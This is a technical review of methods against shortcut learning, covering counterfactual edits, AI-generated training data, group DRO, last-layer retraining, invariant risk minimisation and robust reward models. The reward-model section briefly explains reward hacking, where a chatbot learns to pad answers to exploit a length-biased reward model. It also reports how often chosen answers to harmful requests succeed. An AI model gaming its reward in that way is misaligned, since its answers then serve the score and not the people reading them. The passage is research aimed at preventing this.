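Comparing a set of originals with the same set plus edits favours the edits, because they are extra data. It is still the right comparison for a team that can't get more originals, for instance in a language with few written sources. For a team that can easily collect more, the relevant comparison is between datasets that cost the same, and the result depends on r. Comparing datasets with the same number of examples measures how useful an edit is for training, regardless of its price.

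Negation is associated with contradiction in MultiNLI too, so a model that stops using this shortcut could lose points there. An equal score on MultiNLI therefore doesn't rule out that the edits weakened some shortcut. The negation tests are better evidence, and the edits made results on them worse.

Baselines can't explain why counterfactual edits helped more with film reviews than with natural language inference when the number of examples was the same. A plausible reason is that editors changed a larger share of the core features in film reviews, but nobody has measured that share directly.

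### Choosing the edits

The evidence supports some practical rules for a team that decides to write edits:

1. **Assign the kind of change.** Editors left to themselves may settle on a few quick methods. Ask one to change a quantity, another to change who did what, and another to restructure the sentence. The team should also decide in advance which features may change with the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* warns that if annotators decide this by intuition, it is hard to know what robustness the edits guarantee.
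2. **Keep each original with its edits, and edit towards every other label.** Gardner and colleagues, who devised the z-statistic for words, advise that edits should change the label only about half the time. That suits a set of edits used alone. Suppose 20% of the reviews with some word are positive and editors never touch the word. If every edit reverses the label, the share is 80% among the edits and 50% overall. If half of them do, it is 50% among the edits but 35% overall.
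3. **Count the words that editors add.** Run the z-statistic on each batch. If "not" is piling up in contradictions, ask for contradictions without it and for entailments that contain it.
4. **Mix the edits with plenty of ordinary examples.** A share of 10% avoided most of the harm in the inference experiments, though no study has established the best proportion.
5. **Suggest unusual readings for label-preserving edits.** These edits change only a spurious feature. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, consider a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, whatever the reviewer's opinion. An editor who sees a cheerful review will assume that the writer liked the product, and will write a negative version. But the writer may have been sarcastic, and a sarcastic person who did like the product might have written in a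 neutral tone. If no editor considers that case, the classifier may never learn to ignore a neutral tone.
6. **Run a small trial before paying for thousands of edits.** Time some edits and some new examples to estimate r. Then spend the same amount on each, add them to the same originals, and compare the two models on a test where the suspected shortcut fails.

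## Generating counterfactual training examples with AI models

In December 2025, Román Jaimes used a language model to write 14,631 edits aimed at phrases that give away the label in SNLI. Human editors in the study by Kaushik and colleagues took about four minutes to edit a sentence, so they would have needed about 975 hours to write that many. Because using a model takes so much less human time, a team can generate thousands of edits that target a shortcut it has measured and discard the doubtful ones. But some of the generated labels will be wrong, and the model's writing has its own patterns, which can become new shortcuts as the habits of SNLI's writers did.

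A team can ask a generative model for two kinds of edit. A label-changing edit, such as replacing a duck on a lake with a sparrow, works like the hand-written ones. The unchanged parts of the image appear with both labels, so they don't help the classifier choose between them, even if they include shortcuts nobody had listed. A label-preserving edit keeps the duck but replaces the lake with a lawn. This teaches the classifier to ignore the lake, but the team has to identify the lake as a shortcut first. Either kind of edit fails if the edited image doesn't match its intended label.

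### Editing premises

Polyjuice (2021) could write edits in bulk, but Román Jaimes notes that such tools often lacked the strict logic that inference pairs need. *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) describes DISCO (2023), in which a large language model wrote the edits and a second model, trained on the task, filtered them.

The 2025 pipeline for SNLI works as follows:

1. **Choose the phrases.** Take the 20 two-word phrases in the hypotheses that rank highest as giveaways, such as "nobody is" for contradiction and "tall human" for neutral.
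2. **Edit the premise.** GPT-5-mini changes as few words as it can so that the pair gets a new label, and leaves the hypothesis alone. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it moved two boys on a trampoline inside. Entailment becomes contradiction and the reverse, while neutral pairs go half to each.
3. **Check the edit.** GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judge whether the edit is small, natural and correctly labelled. Both must approve.
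4. **Balance the sampling.** Each pass through the data combines the 14,631 edits and their originals with a fresh random sample of 29,262 ordinary pairs.

Román Jaimes started with a small network already trained on SNLI and used the same pipeline to build a challenge test of 468 original examples and their edited versions.

| Further training | Ordinary SNLI pairs | Challenge test | Both versions right |
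|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Edits and their originals | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Judging by the scores, the network at first got both versions right in 297 cases, exactly one right in 170 and neither right in one. A network that keeps its old answer when the premise changes would produce this pattern. After the mixed training, the network got exactly one version right in 87 cases.

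Wrong labels on the edited sentences would produce the same result, because a network that classified both sentences correctly would be marked wrong on the edited version. The same generator and judges also produced both the challenge test and the training edits, so part of the 17.5-point gain may come from learning how they label. The evaluation used no other dataset, and Román Jaimes gives no error rate for the labels.

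One likely source of error is the instruction that judges treat the premise as a complete description of the scene, so that anything it leaves out does not exist. Under that rule, "Two dogs are running through a field" contradicts "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the premise mentions no stick. SNLI's own instructions use this pair as an example of neutral. The judges could therefore accept an edit meant to turn a neutral pair into a contradiction even if it hardly changed the premise, and such errors would all label neutral pairs as contradictions.

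The generator is also never set to produce neutral pairs. These make up a third of SNLI but only about a sixth of the edits and originals combined, so a network trained only on that combined set may learn to predict "neutral" too rarely. That could explain part of its 5.3-point loss on ordinary pairs. Román Jaimes attributes the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Adding ordinary pairs to the training data would help with both problems.

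One of the reported checks is weak evidence that the edits worked. In the challenge test, only 50% of the hypotheses with "nobody is" are labeled as contradictions, down from 100% in the training data. But the pipeline assigns the opposite label to every edit, so the share would be 50% even if every edit had failed. The instructions also suggest changing the subject, the action or the setting, which may leave other core features untouched and cause the harm that Joshi and He found with incomplete edits.

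### Editing passages to change the answer

When a model answers questions about a passage, it can take a shortcut by recalling the answer from its earlier training instead of reading. Kehelella and Dutta wanted to train a small "student" model to copy a larger "teacher" from only 16 to 256 examples. They used GPT-4o-mini to propose a new answer similar to the original, such as a different date, and then change the passage to support it. A model that recalls the original answer therefore gets the question wrong.

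They kept an edit only if the teacher followed it, which they measured with this score:

score = (loss with the passage / loss without it) / (overlap + δ)

The loss is low when the teacher finds the new answer likely. The overlap, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of the teacher's own answer match those of the new one. δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the edited passage cuts the loss from 4 to 0.4 and the teacher gives exactly the new answer. The score is then 0.1, below their limit of 0.3. If the loss fell only to 2, the score would be 0.5 and they would discard the edit.

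The main comparison used two training sets of the same size. One was half original examples and half edited versions of them, and the baseline was all originals. The figures below are average F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | T5: originals | T5: with edits | Qwen2.5: originals | Qwen2.5: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same five datasets | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
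| Three other datasets | 53.4 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Passages with a substituted answer | 66.7 | 69.6 | 49.2 | 53.6 |

The last row is the most relevant to the shortcut, and it has Qwen2.5's largest gain. But the baseline was weak because it used the examples the teacher was least certain about. In a separate experiment, Kehelella and Dutta trained students on 100 originals at a time. The least certain third of the data gave an average F1 of 66, and the other two thirds gave 72 to 73. Choosing easier originals might therefore improve results more than the edits did, without needing a generator.

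Because the filter requires the teacher to follow the new passage, it also tends to discard edits that the teacher answers from memory, which are the examples that would best correct the shortcut. On TriviaQA, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave the exact answer to 73% of questions with the original passages but only 31% with altered ones, so it seems to have relied heavily on memory. The method also works only for answers that are people, places, organisations, dates or numbers.

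### Redrawing the background of a photograph

Image generators can make label-preserving edits by keeping an object and replacing what surrounds it. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, did this in July 2026:

1. A detector finds the object that the label names, and a second program traces its outline to make a mask.
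2. An image generator fills in everything outside the mask from a text prompt. Each Waterbirds photograph gets two water backgrounds and two land backgrounds.
3. The program pastes the original object back, using a slightly shrunken mask with blurred edges.
4. The detector looks for the object again, and the program discards the image if it finds none.
5. The network first learns to give similar internal representations to images of the same object on different backgrounds. It then learns the labels, with most weight on the group where it does worst.

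If every generated image is kept, the share of Waterbirds training photographs whose background matches the bird falls from 95% to 59%. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of training with generated images to that of methods that don't use them. Group DRO gives the most weight to the worst-performing group during training, and DFR retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | NICO++ (foxes and wolves) |
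|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Redrawn backgrounds | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The gains over DFR on Waterbirds and NICO++ are smaller than the variation between training runs. On MetaShift the gain is substantial, although DaC, an earlier method that recombines parts of existing images, reached 78.3%. MetaShift is the smallest of the three datasets, with 1,123 training images, so extra images may have helped most there.

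On Waterbirds, the redrawn images did not help by themselves. When Yadav and colleagues trained directly on them, without the step that matches representations, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, lower than Group DRO reached without the images. The final score also depended heavily on ordinary training choices, falling to 85.8% without lower learning rates for the network's early layers.

Yadav and colleagues did not measure how often the masks were wrong, but errors would affect what the network learns. If a mask cut off a duck's webbed feet, the generator would draw something different in their place in each version. Training rewards the network for ignoring whatever differs between versions, so the network would learn to ignore feet, a core feature of waterbirds. A mask that was too large would leave a rim of the original lake around the duck in every version, and the network could still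 use that rim as a shortcut. Shrinking the mask would make this less common but would cut off parts of the bird more often.

The detector can also bring back the correlation between object and background. The final NICO++ training set had 8,326 of a possible 10,030 images, so about one in six dropped out. If a detector recognised 95% of ducks on water but only 80% of ducks on land, a set split evenly between the two backgrounds would end up with 54% of its ducks on water.

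Every redrawn image keeps the label of its source photograph, which is reliable only if the label doesn't depend on the surroundings. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, half of the redrawn Waterbirds images would have the wrong label. The surroundings may also show how large an animal is, so a generator that puts a wolf in front of badly scaled boulders hides a real difference between wolves and foxes. One check is to have people label a sample of the redrawn images without seeing the originals.

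### Reward models

Developers of chatbots often use a reward model, a classifier that predicts which of two answers to a question people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is

σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. If people in the training data tended to prefer longer answers because those were more complete, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the chatbot will learn to pad its answers. Exploiting a reward model in this way is called reward hacking.

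Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add generated pairs to the training data in a method they call Crome:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash names five qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites a rejected answer to improve one quality, or a preferred answer to worsen one, and tries to leave everything else alone. The better version gets the "preferred" label.
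3. The program takes two answers and puts them under an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair gets the label "tie".
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the researchers keep those on which it is unsure or wrong.

The final training set had about 3.5 times as many pairs as the original 60,000. For tied pairs, with d = r₁ − r₂, the training loss is

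−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

Rewriting an answer to be more accurate often makes it longer, so the improved pairs could teach the reward model to prefer longer answers. The ties address this because the same two answers are rated equal under an unrelated question, despite their different lengths. But a reward model could fit both kinds of pair by ignoring length only when neither answer is relevant, and still prefer longer answers everywhere else.

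Ties between relevant answers would close that gap. Srivastava and colleagues tried two kinds, both closer to pairs that differ only in style. In one, the generator rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse one's style. In the other, it paraphrases an answer. Both are harder to get right, because a rewrite meant to change only the style can also change the quality. All the versions with ties did better than the version without them. Ties using unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Ties with matched content worked best on reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of RewardBench's examples while mostly preserving their meaning.

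These accuracies are for the main version, which is built on the language model Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds answers taken from other questions.

| Test | Standard reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the training source | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Crome's gain on reWordBench is good evidence of less reliance on wording and format, and it came with little loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs. On RewardBench, the improvement came mainly from safety (77.5% to 87.1%) and reasoning (85.9% to 94.4%). Some of that improvement may come from information in the generator's rewrites rather than from removing a shortcut. With a weaker generator, Gemma-3-27B, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench.

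The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers to harmful requests. With two answers to choose from, the requests succeeded 32.2% of the time under Crome and 32.8% under the standard model. With 32 answers, the rates rose to 39.4% and 42.1%. Choosing from more answers therefore made the selected answers less safe under both models, though less so under Crome.

### Separating the features inside the model

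Training can also make a reward model more robust without generated data. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the model's internal representation of an answer into two lists of numbers and compute the reward from only one of them. A small extra predictor predicts people's preferences from the other list, and training adjusts the network to make those predictions fail. The network must still be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two lists together, and a further penalty limits how much information each list can hold.

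To test the method, the researchers planted a shortcut by putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. The method's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than when it was trained without the phrase, while a standard reward model lost 11.4 points. Without planted phrases, average accuracy on data from other sources rose from 83.0% to 85.6% in mathematics and from 59.7% to 62.3% in dialogue.

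The reason the method works is less clear. In the altered training data, the planted phrase predicts which answer people preferred, so removing predictive information from the unused list should, if anything, move the phrase into the list that determines the reward. The limit on information may exclude the phrase, but nothing in the training data marks it as spurious. Accuracy on the planted-phrase test fell by 24.6 points when Yang and colleagues removed the limits on both lists, and by 3.3 points when they removed the extra predictor.

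The results don't show whether this works better than Crome, because the two studies used different models, data and tests. Separation avoids the cost and label errors of generation, but people can read Crome's pairs to find out what a model would learn from them. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) takes a third approach, penalising rewards that correlate with named shortcuts such as length or tone. Like a label-preserving edit, this requires a list of suspected shortcuts.

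### Checking the generated labels

Suppose a generator writes 5,000 examples and 10% have the wrong label, so using them all would add 500 errors to the training set. If a model judge wrongly approves a fifth of the bad examples, 100 remain. A second judge with the same error rate would reduce that to 20 if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, but would remove none if it wrongly approved the same 100. Román Jaimes used GPT-5-mini both to write edits and to judge them, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

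Filtering by a classifier's answers can help or hurt. Suppose there are two possible labels and the classifier is right about 80% of the examples, whether or not their generated labels are correct:

| Examples kept | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,500 | 500 | 10% |
| Those where the classifier agrees with the label | 3,600 | 100 | 2.7% |
| Those where it disagrees | 900 | 400 | 31% |

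Keeping only the examples whose labels the classifier agrees with, much as Kehelella and Dutta do with their teacher model, gives clean labels but discards all 900 correctly labeled examples that the classifier gets wrong, including those on which its shortcut fails. Crome partly does the opposite. Keeping the examples on which the classifier and label disagree saves those 900 but triples the label error rate. A team should therefore measure label errors after the last filter, on the examples it will use.

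A random sample of 200, checked by hand, is enough to put a limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 1.5%. A team that finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.5%. The same reasoning gives the other limits:

| Errors found in 200 | Estimated rate | 95% upper limit | Limit for 5,000 examples |
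|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% | about 75 errors |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5% | about 225 |
| 10 | 5% | 8.3% | about 415 |
| 20 | 10% | 14.2% | about 710 |

A team that wants to be confident that the error rate is below 5% can accept at most four errors in the sample. The checkers should label each example without seeing the intended label, since people tend to accept an answer they are shown.

The distribution of errors also matters more than the total. Five hundred scattered errors mostly add noise, but a model trained on 500 neutral pairs mislabelled as contradictions learns a wrong rule. The team should therefore count errors separately for each kind of edit and check more examples of any kind that seems to have a high error rate. The extra examples are needed because small samples give only rough estimates. For example, five errors in 50 edits of one kind are compatible with a true rate of about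 3% to 22%.

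## Training methods that discount the shortcut

When a team can't collect new examples or edit the ones it has, for instance because the scans come from a closed archive, it can still change how much each example counts in training. Some methods for doing this need a group label (the class and the value of the spurious feature) for every training example, some need group labels for a small set, and some need none for training.

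Researchers mostly compare these methods on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, contains composite photographs. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task in CelebA is to tell whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is the person's sex.

| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
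|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | Women, not blond | 71,629 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | Men, not blond | 66,874 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | Blond women | 22,880 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | Blond men | 1,387 |

(Some later papers swap the Waterbirds counts for the two kinds of bird.) In CelebA, the correlation between gender and hair color is one-sided. Only 2% of the men are blond, so "not blond" is nearly always right for a man, but 24% of the women are blond, so hair color is harder to predict for a woman.

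### Balancing the groups

If every training example has a group label, the simplest remedy is to make the groups count equally. Subsampling does this by discarding examples. In the thousand bird photographs, it would keep 25 from each group. On those 100, the background rule would make 50 mistakes and the shape rule would make 10.

Reweighting keeps all the photographs but multiplies the loss on each rare one by 475/25, so it counts 19 times as much as a common one. The background rule's 50 mistakes then count as 950. The shape rule makes 95 mistakes on common photographs and 5 on rare ones, which together count as 190. Either way, training now favours the shape rule, which scores 90% against the background rule's 50%.

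Reweighting and subsampling can still produce different networks. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, and multiplying a loss of nearly zero by 19 still leaves it nearly zero. Reweighting therefore needs regularisation to prevent a perfect fit, such as stopping training early or penalising large weights in the network. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured this on four datasets. Restricting the choice to weakly regularised models lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 12 points for reweighting, but only 1.5 for subsampling.

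Subsampling works surprisingly well given how much data it discards. Idrissi and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds using only 224 of the 4,795 images. So few images were probably enough because the network had already been trained on ImageNet. The researchers also ask whether these benchmarks are too easy. They recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it is fast. A pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 33 for reweighting.

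### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Reweighting sets the weights by group size, but a small group isn't always a hard one. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets them by how badly the network is doing on each group. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so the method keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and changes them gradually. Each step works as follows:

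1. Pick a group g at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Suppose the four bird groups start with weights of 25% each, the loss is 2 in each of the two rare groups and 0.1 in each of the others, and η is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, each rare group would have a weight of about 43% after ten updates per group, and each common one about 7%. In practice, the losses on the rare groups fall as the network improves, and their weights stop growing.

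Like reweighting, group DRO needs regularisation. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, group DRO and standard training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA when they fitted the training data perfectly. With a penalty on large weights 1,000 times the usual strength, group DRO rose to 86.7%, while standard training fell to 37.8%. When a network can't fit every training example, standard training sacrifices accuracy on the rare group.

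A network's accuracy also falls more from training to testing for small groups than for large ones. On Waterbirds, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To correct for this, the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a setting to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. With C = 4, the small groups gained accuracy at the expense of the large ones.

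Group DRO's advantage over fixed weights is clearest on MultiNLI, where the groups are defined by the label and whether a negation word is present. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 64.8% for reweighting. Only 1,521 of the roughly 206,000 training pairs are entailments with a negation, so weighting the groups equally makes each of these pairs count 44 times as much as an entailment without one. Group DRO can apply a milder correction than equal weighting, which Idrissi and colleagues suggest is too strong for a shortcut that helps on only a small part of the data.

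### Retraining only the last layer

Labelling every training example for its background is expensive. Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for a small extra set. The last layer of a classifier takes the features that the earlier layers have computed, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up to reach a decision. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed this procedure, which they call deep feature reweighting (DFR):

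1. Train the whole network in the standard way on all the data.
2. Take a small labelled set that played no part in training, and subsample it so that every group is the same size.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to the balanced set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The strength of this penalty is the only setting to tune.
4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

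Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Because only the last layer had changed, the earlier layers must already have computed features that identify birds and hair colour, but standard training had given those features too little weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by putting the birds on a plain grey background. Each row below shows a network that had standard training on a different version of Waterbirds.

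| Backgrounds that match in training | Worst group, ordinary test | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen a duck on land in Waterbirds could recognise ducks once the background was removed. But these networks had all been trained on ImageNet first and may have learned to recognise birds there. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on images that join a simple digit to a harder object, as in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a network with a new last layer could recognise the harder object almost as well as if the digit had never been there. When the digit always matched the label, the network could still recognise the harder object if it was a second digit or an item of clothing,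 but not if it was a car or truck.

Last-layer retraining therefore works only if the network has learned the core feature in a form that a weighted sum can separate from the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. This fits the earlier finding that individual neurons only partly separate spurious features from others.

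The same limit appears on ImageNet, where standard networks tend to classify objects by texture. On images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, a standard network classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

### Upweighting the errors of a first model

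If the training data has no group labels, a first model's mistakes can be used instead. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a network for a short time, list the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a second network on the same data with each of those examples repeated several times. A briefly trained network tends to learn only the shortcut, so its errors should be mostly on examples where the shortcut fails.

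If the first network were the background classifier, its errors would be exactly the 50 rare bird photographs, and repeating them 19 times would have the same effect as reweighting the groups. If it trained for too long, it might make no errors, and the second round would be ordinary training. Some of its errors will be mislabelled images, as with any selection of hard examples.

Across four datasets, Liu and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over standard training, closing 75% of the gap to group DRO. It also did much better than a related method that repeatedly picks out the highest-loss examples and trains on those. But it still needs a validation set with group labels to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples that network got wrong.

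Idrissi and colleagues found that the two-stage method had almost no advantage over standard training tuned equally hard, averaging 74.1% against 73.5% on the same four datasets. Reweighting the classes alone, which requires no knowledge of the spurious feature, reached 76.2%. This works because the rare groups in these datasets often belong to a rare class, as blond men do, so it may not help on datasets without this pattern.

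### How the methods compare

The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Group labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, carefully tuned | None | 85.5% | 79.7% | Idrissi and colleagues |
| Upweighting a first model's errors | None | 86.7% | 81.1% | Kirichenko and colleagues, as a baseline |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set | 92.9% | 88.3% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
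| Subsampling to equal groups | All | 89.1% | 85.6% | Idrissi and colleagues |
| Reweighting to equal groups | All | 88.0% | 83.3% | *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* |
| Group DRO | All | 91.4% | 88.9% | *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* |

All of these methods also used group labels in a validation set to choose their settings.

Simple balancing comes close to the more elaborate methods. When Idrissi and colleagues ran the methods themselves, group DRO averaged 80.5% over four datasets and subsampling averaged 78.8%. The whole difference comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2%, slightly ahead of group DRO at 81.3%.

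The smaller differences in the CelebA column could easily be due to chance. The test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 88% on that group has a standard error of 2.4 points, which is larger than the 0.6-point difference between group DRO and last-layer retraining.

The choice of baseline matters more. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports 63.7% for standard training on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, while the table gives 85.5% and 79.7%. All these networks had the same architecture and ImageNet pretraining. The gap between the two standard training results is larger than the gap between the better one and any method in the table. A reported gain of 25 points over standard training may therefore be mostly due to how little effort went into the baseline.

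### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant for teams that know which environment each example came from, such as a hospital or country, but not what the shortcut is. It trains a model to use features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. If a feature's relation to the label changes between environments, the best way to use it changes too, so the method should reject it.

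Solving that problem exactly is too hard, so in practice the method adds a penalty to the loss L_e in each environment e:

minimise: sum over e of [ L_e + λ × (slope of L_e)² ]

The slope shows how L_e would change if someone multiplied all the classifier's outputs by a number slightly above 1. It is zero when the classifier's confidence is right for that environment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a classifier that uses a single feature and always has the same confidence c, the slope has a simple form:

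slope = log(c / (1 − c)) × (c − p_e)

where p_e is how often the feature gives the right label in environment e. The table applies this to birds from two countries, with c set to the average of the two rates, which minimises the loss before the penalty.

| Feature | Right in each country | Total loss | Total squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% and 90% | 0.650 | 0 |
| Background | 99% and 88% | 0.481 | 0.0430 |
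| Background | 95% and 92% | 0.481 | 0.0032 |

The background has the lower loss in both cases, so a classifier trained the standard way would use it. If the classifier could use only one feature, IRM would switch it to shape once λ was above about 4 in the first pair of countries. The second pair would need a λ above about 50 because its environments differ less.

The best-known demonstration of invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses coloured digits. Arjovsky and colleagues made the digit's shape agree with the label 75% of the time in both training and test data. Its colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A model trained the standard way scored 17% on the test, and one trained with IRM scored 67%. The best possible score from shape alone is 75%.

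The method is known to fail in several situations:

- **Too few environments.** Like the search that Zhou and colleagues analysed, IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved this for a linear model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). A real photograph could have dozens of spurious features.
- **Nonlinear features.** They also showed that a nonlinear classifier can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly on the training environments and still use the shortcut on data that look very different from them.
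- **A perfect fit.** If a network memorises its training examples, its confidence is right in every environment. All the slopes are then close to zero, whichever features it uses.

### Choosing settings, and on which data

Results on the coloured digits also depend heavily on the data used to choose λ and the other settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed in 2021 to compare such methods fairly. It contains seven image datasets, each drawn from several sources, and models are trained on all but one source and tested on the one left out. Every method gets the same network and the same number of randomly chosen settings. No method beat standard training by more than about one percentage point in average accuracy.

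DomainBed offers three ways to choose the settings:

1. Hold back some examples from each training source, and keep the settings that score best on those.
2. Leave out each training source in turn, and keep the settings that do best on the source left out.
3. Use examples from the test source itself.

On DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, IRM and standard training both scored about 52% when their settings were chosen using validation examples from the training sources. When the settings were chosen using labelled examples from the new source, IRM scored roughly 68% and standard training 58%. The search had therefore included settings that made IRM work, but they could not be identified from the training sources' validation examples, because colour still helps on those examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its makers say how to choose its settings.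 They regard choosing settings with labelled data from the new source as a diagnostic and not as a fair test, since a team that had such data could train on it.

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven training methods, first choosing settings by worst-group validation accuracy and then by average validation accuracy. The switch to average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points for standard training, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. In the first comparison, the best and worst methods differed by 10.9 points, so knowing the groups in the validation set mattered about as much as the choice of method, or more.

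A team with a small budget for group labels should therefore spend it on validation and test examples first. Kirichenko and colleagues argue for also using the labelled validation examples to fit part of the model. They use half of these examples to choose the penalty, then refit the last layer on all of them. The test examples have to stay out of both steps.

When the groups are unknown, the closest substitute is to hold out whole data sources, provided the sources differ in how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. Testing every setting with each source held out in turn may take dozens of training runs.

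### A comparison on medical images

Müller and Berens (2026) compare training methods in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They tied a known spurious feature to the label in 95% of the training images, then tested on data where the tie was absent or reversed. In chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the spurious feature was the patient's sex. In retinal scans, the task was to detect drusen (small deposits under the retina), and the spurious feature was an artificial pattern imitating scanner noise.

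Besides rebalancing, they tested methods that separate the features inside the network, as Yang and colleagues did with reward models. The network represents each input as two lists of numbers, one for predicting the disease and the other for predicting the spurious feature, and training penalises any statistical dependence between them. That dependence can be measured with distance correlation or with mutual information, estimated by a second network. An adversarial method instead uses a single list and trains the network so that the spurious feature can't be predicted from it.

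The table shows AUC, in percent, on the tests with the reversed tie. Guessing gives 50.

| Method | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 46 ± 4 | 74 ± 15 |
| Rebalancing | 84 ± 5 | 90 ± 9 |
| Adversarial training | 64 ± 4 | 93 ± 5 |
| Distance correlation | 49 ± 9 | 88 ± 5 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 85 ± 4 | 98 ± 0 |
| Mutual information | 85 ± 3 | 97 ± 1 |

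Rebalancing alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the X-rays. Müller and Berens conclude that combining it with separation works best. The results on the retinal scans support this, but the one-point difference on the X-rays is well within the variation between runs. The mutual information method did as well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 2 for rebalancing and 3 for rebalancing with distance correlation.

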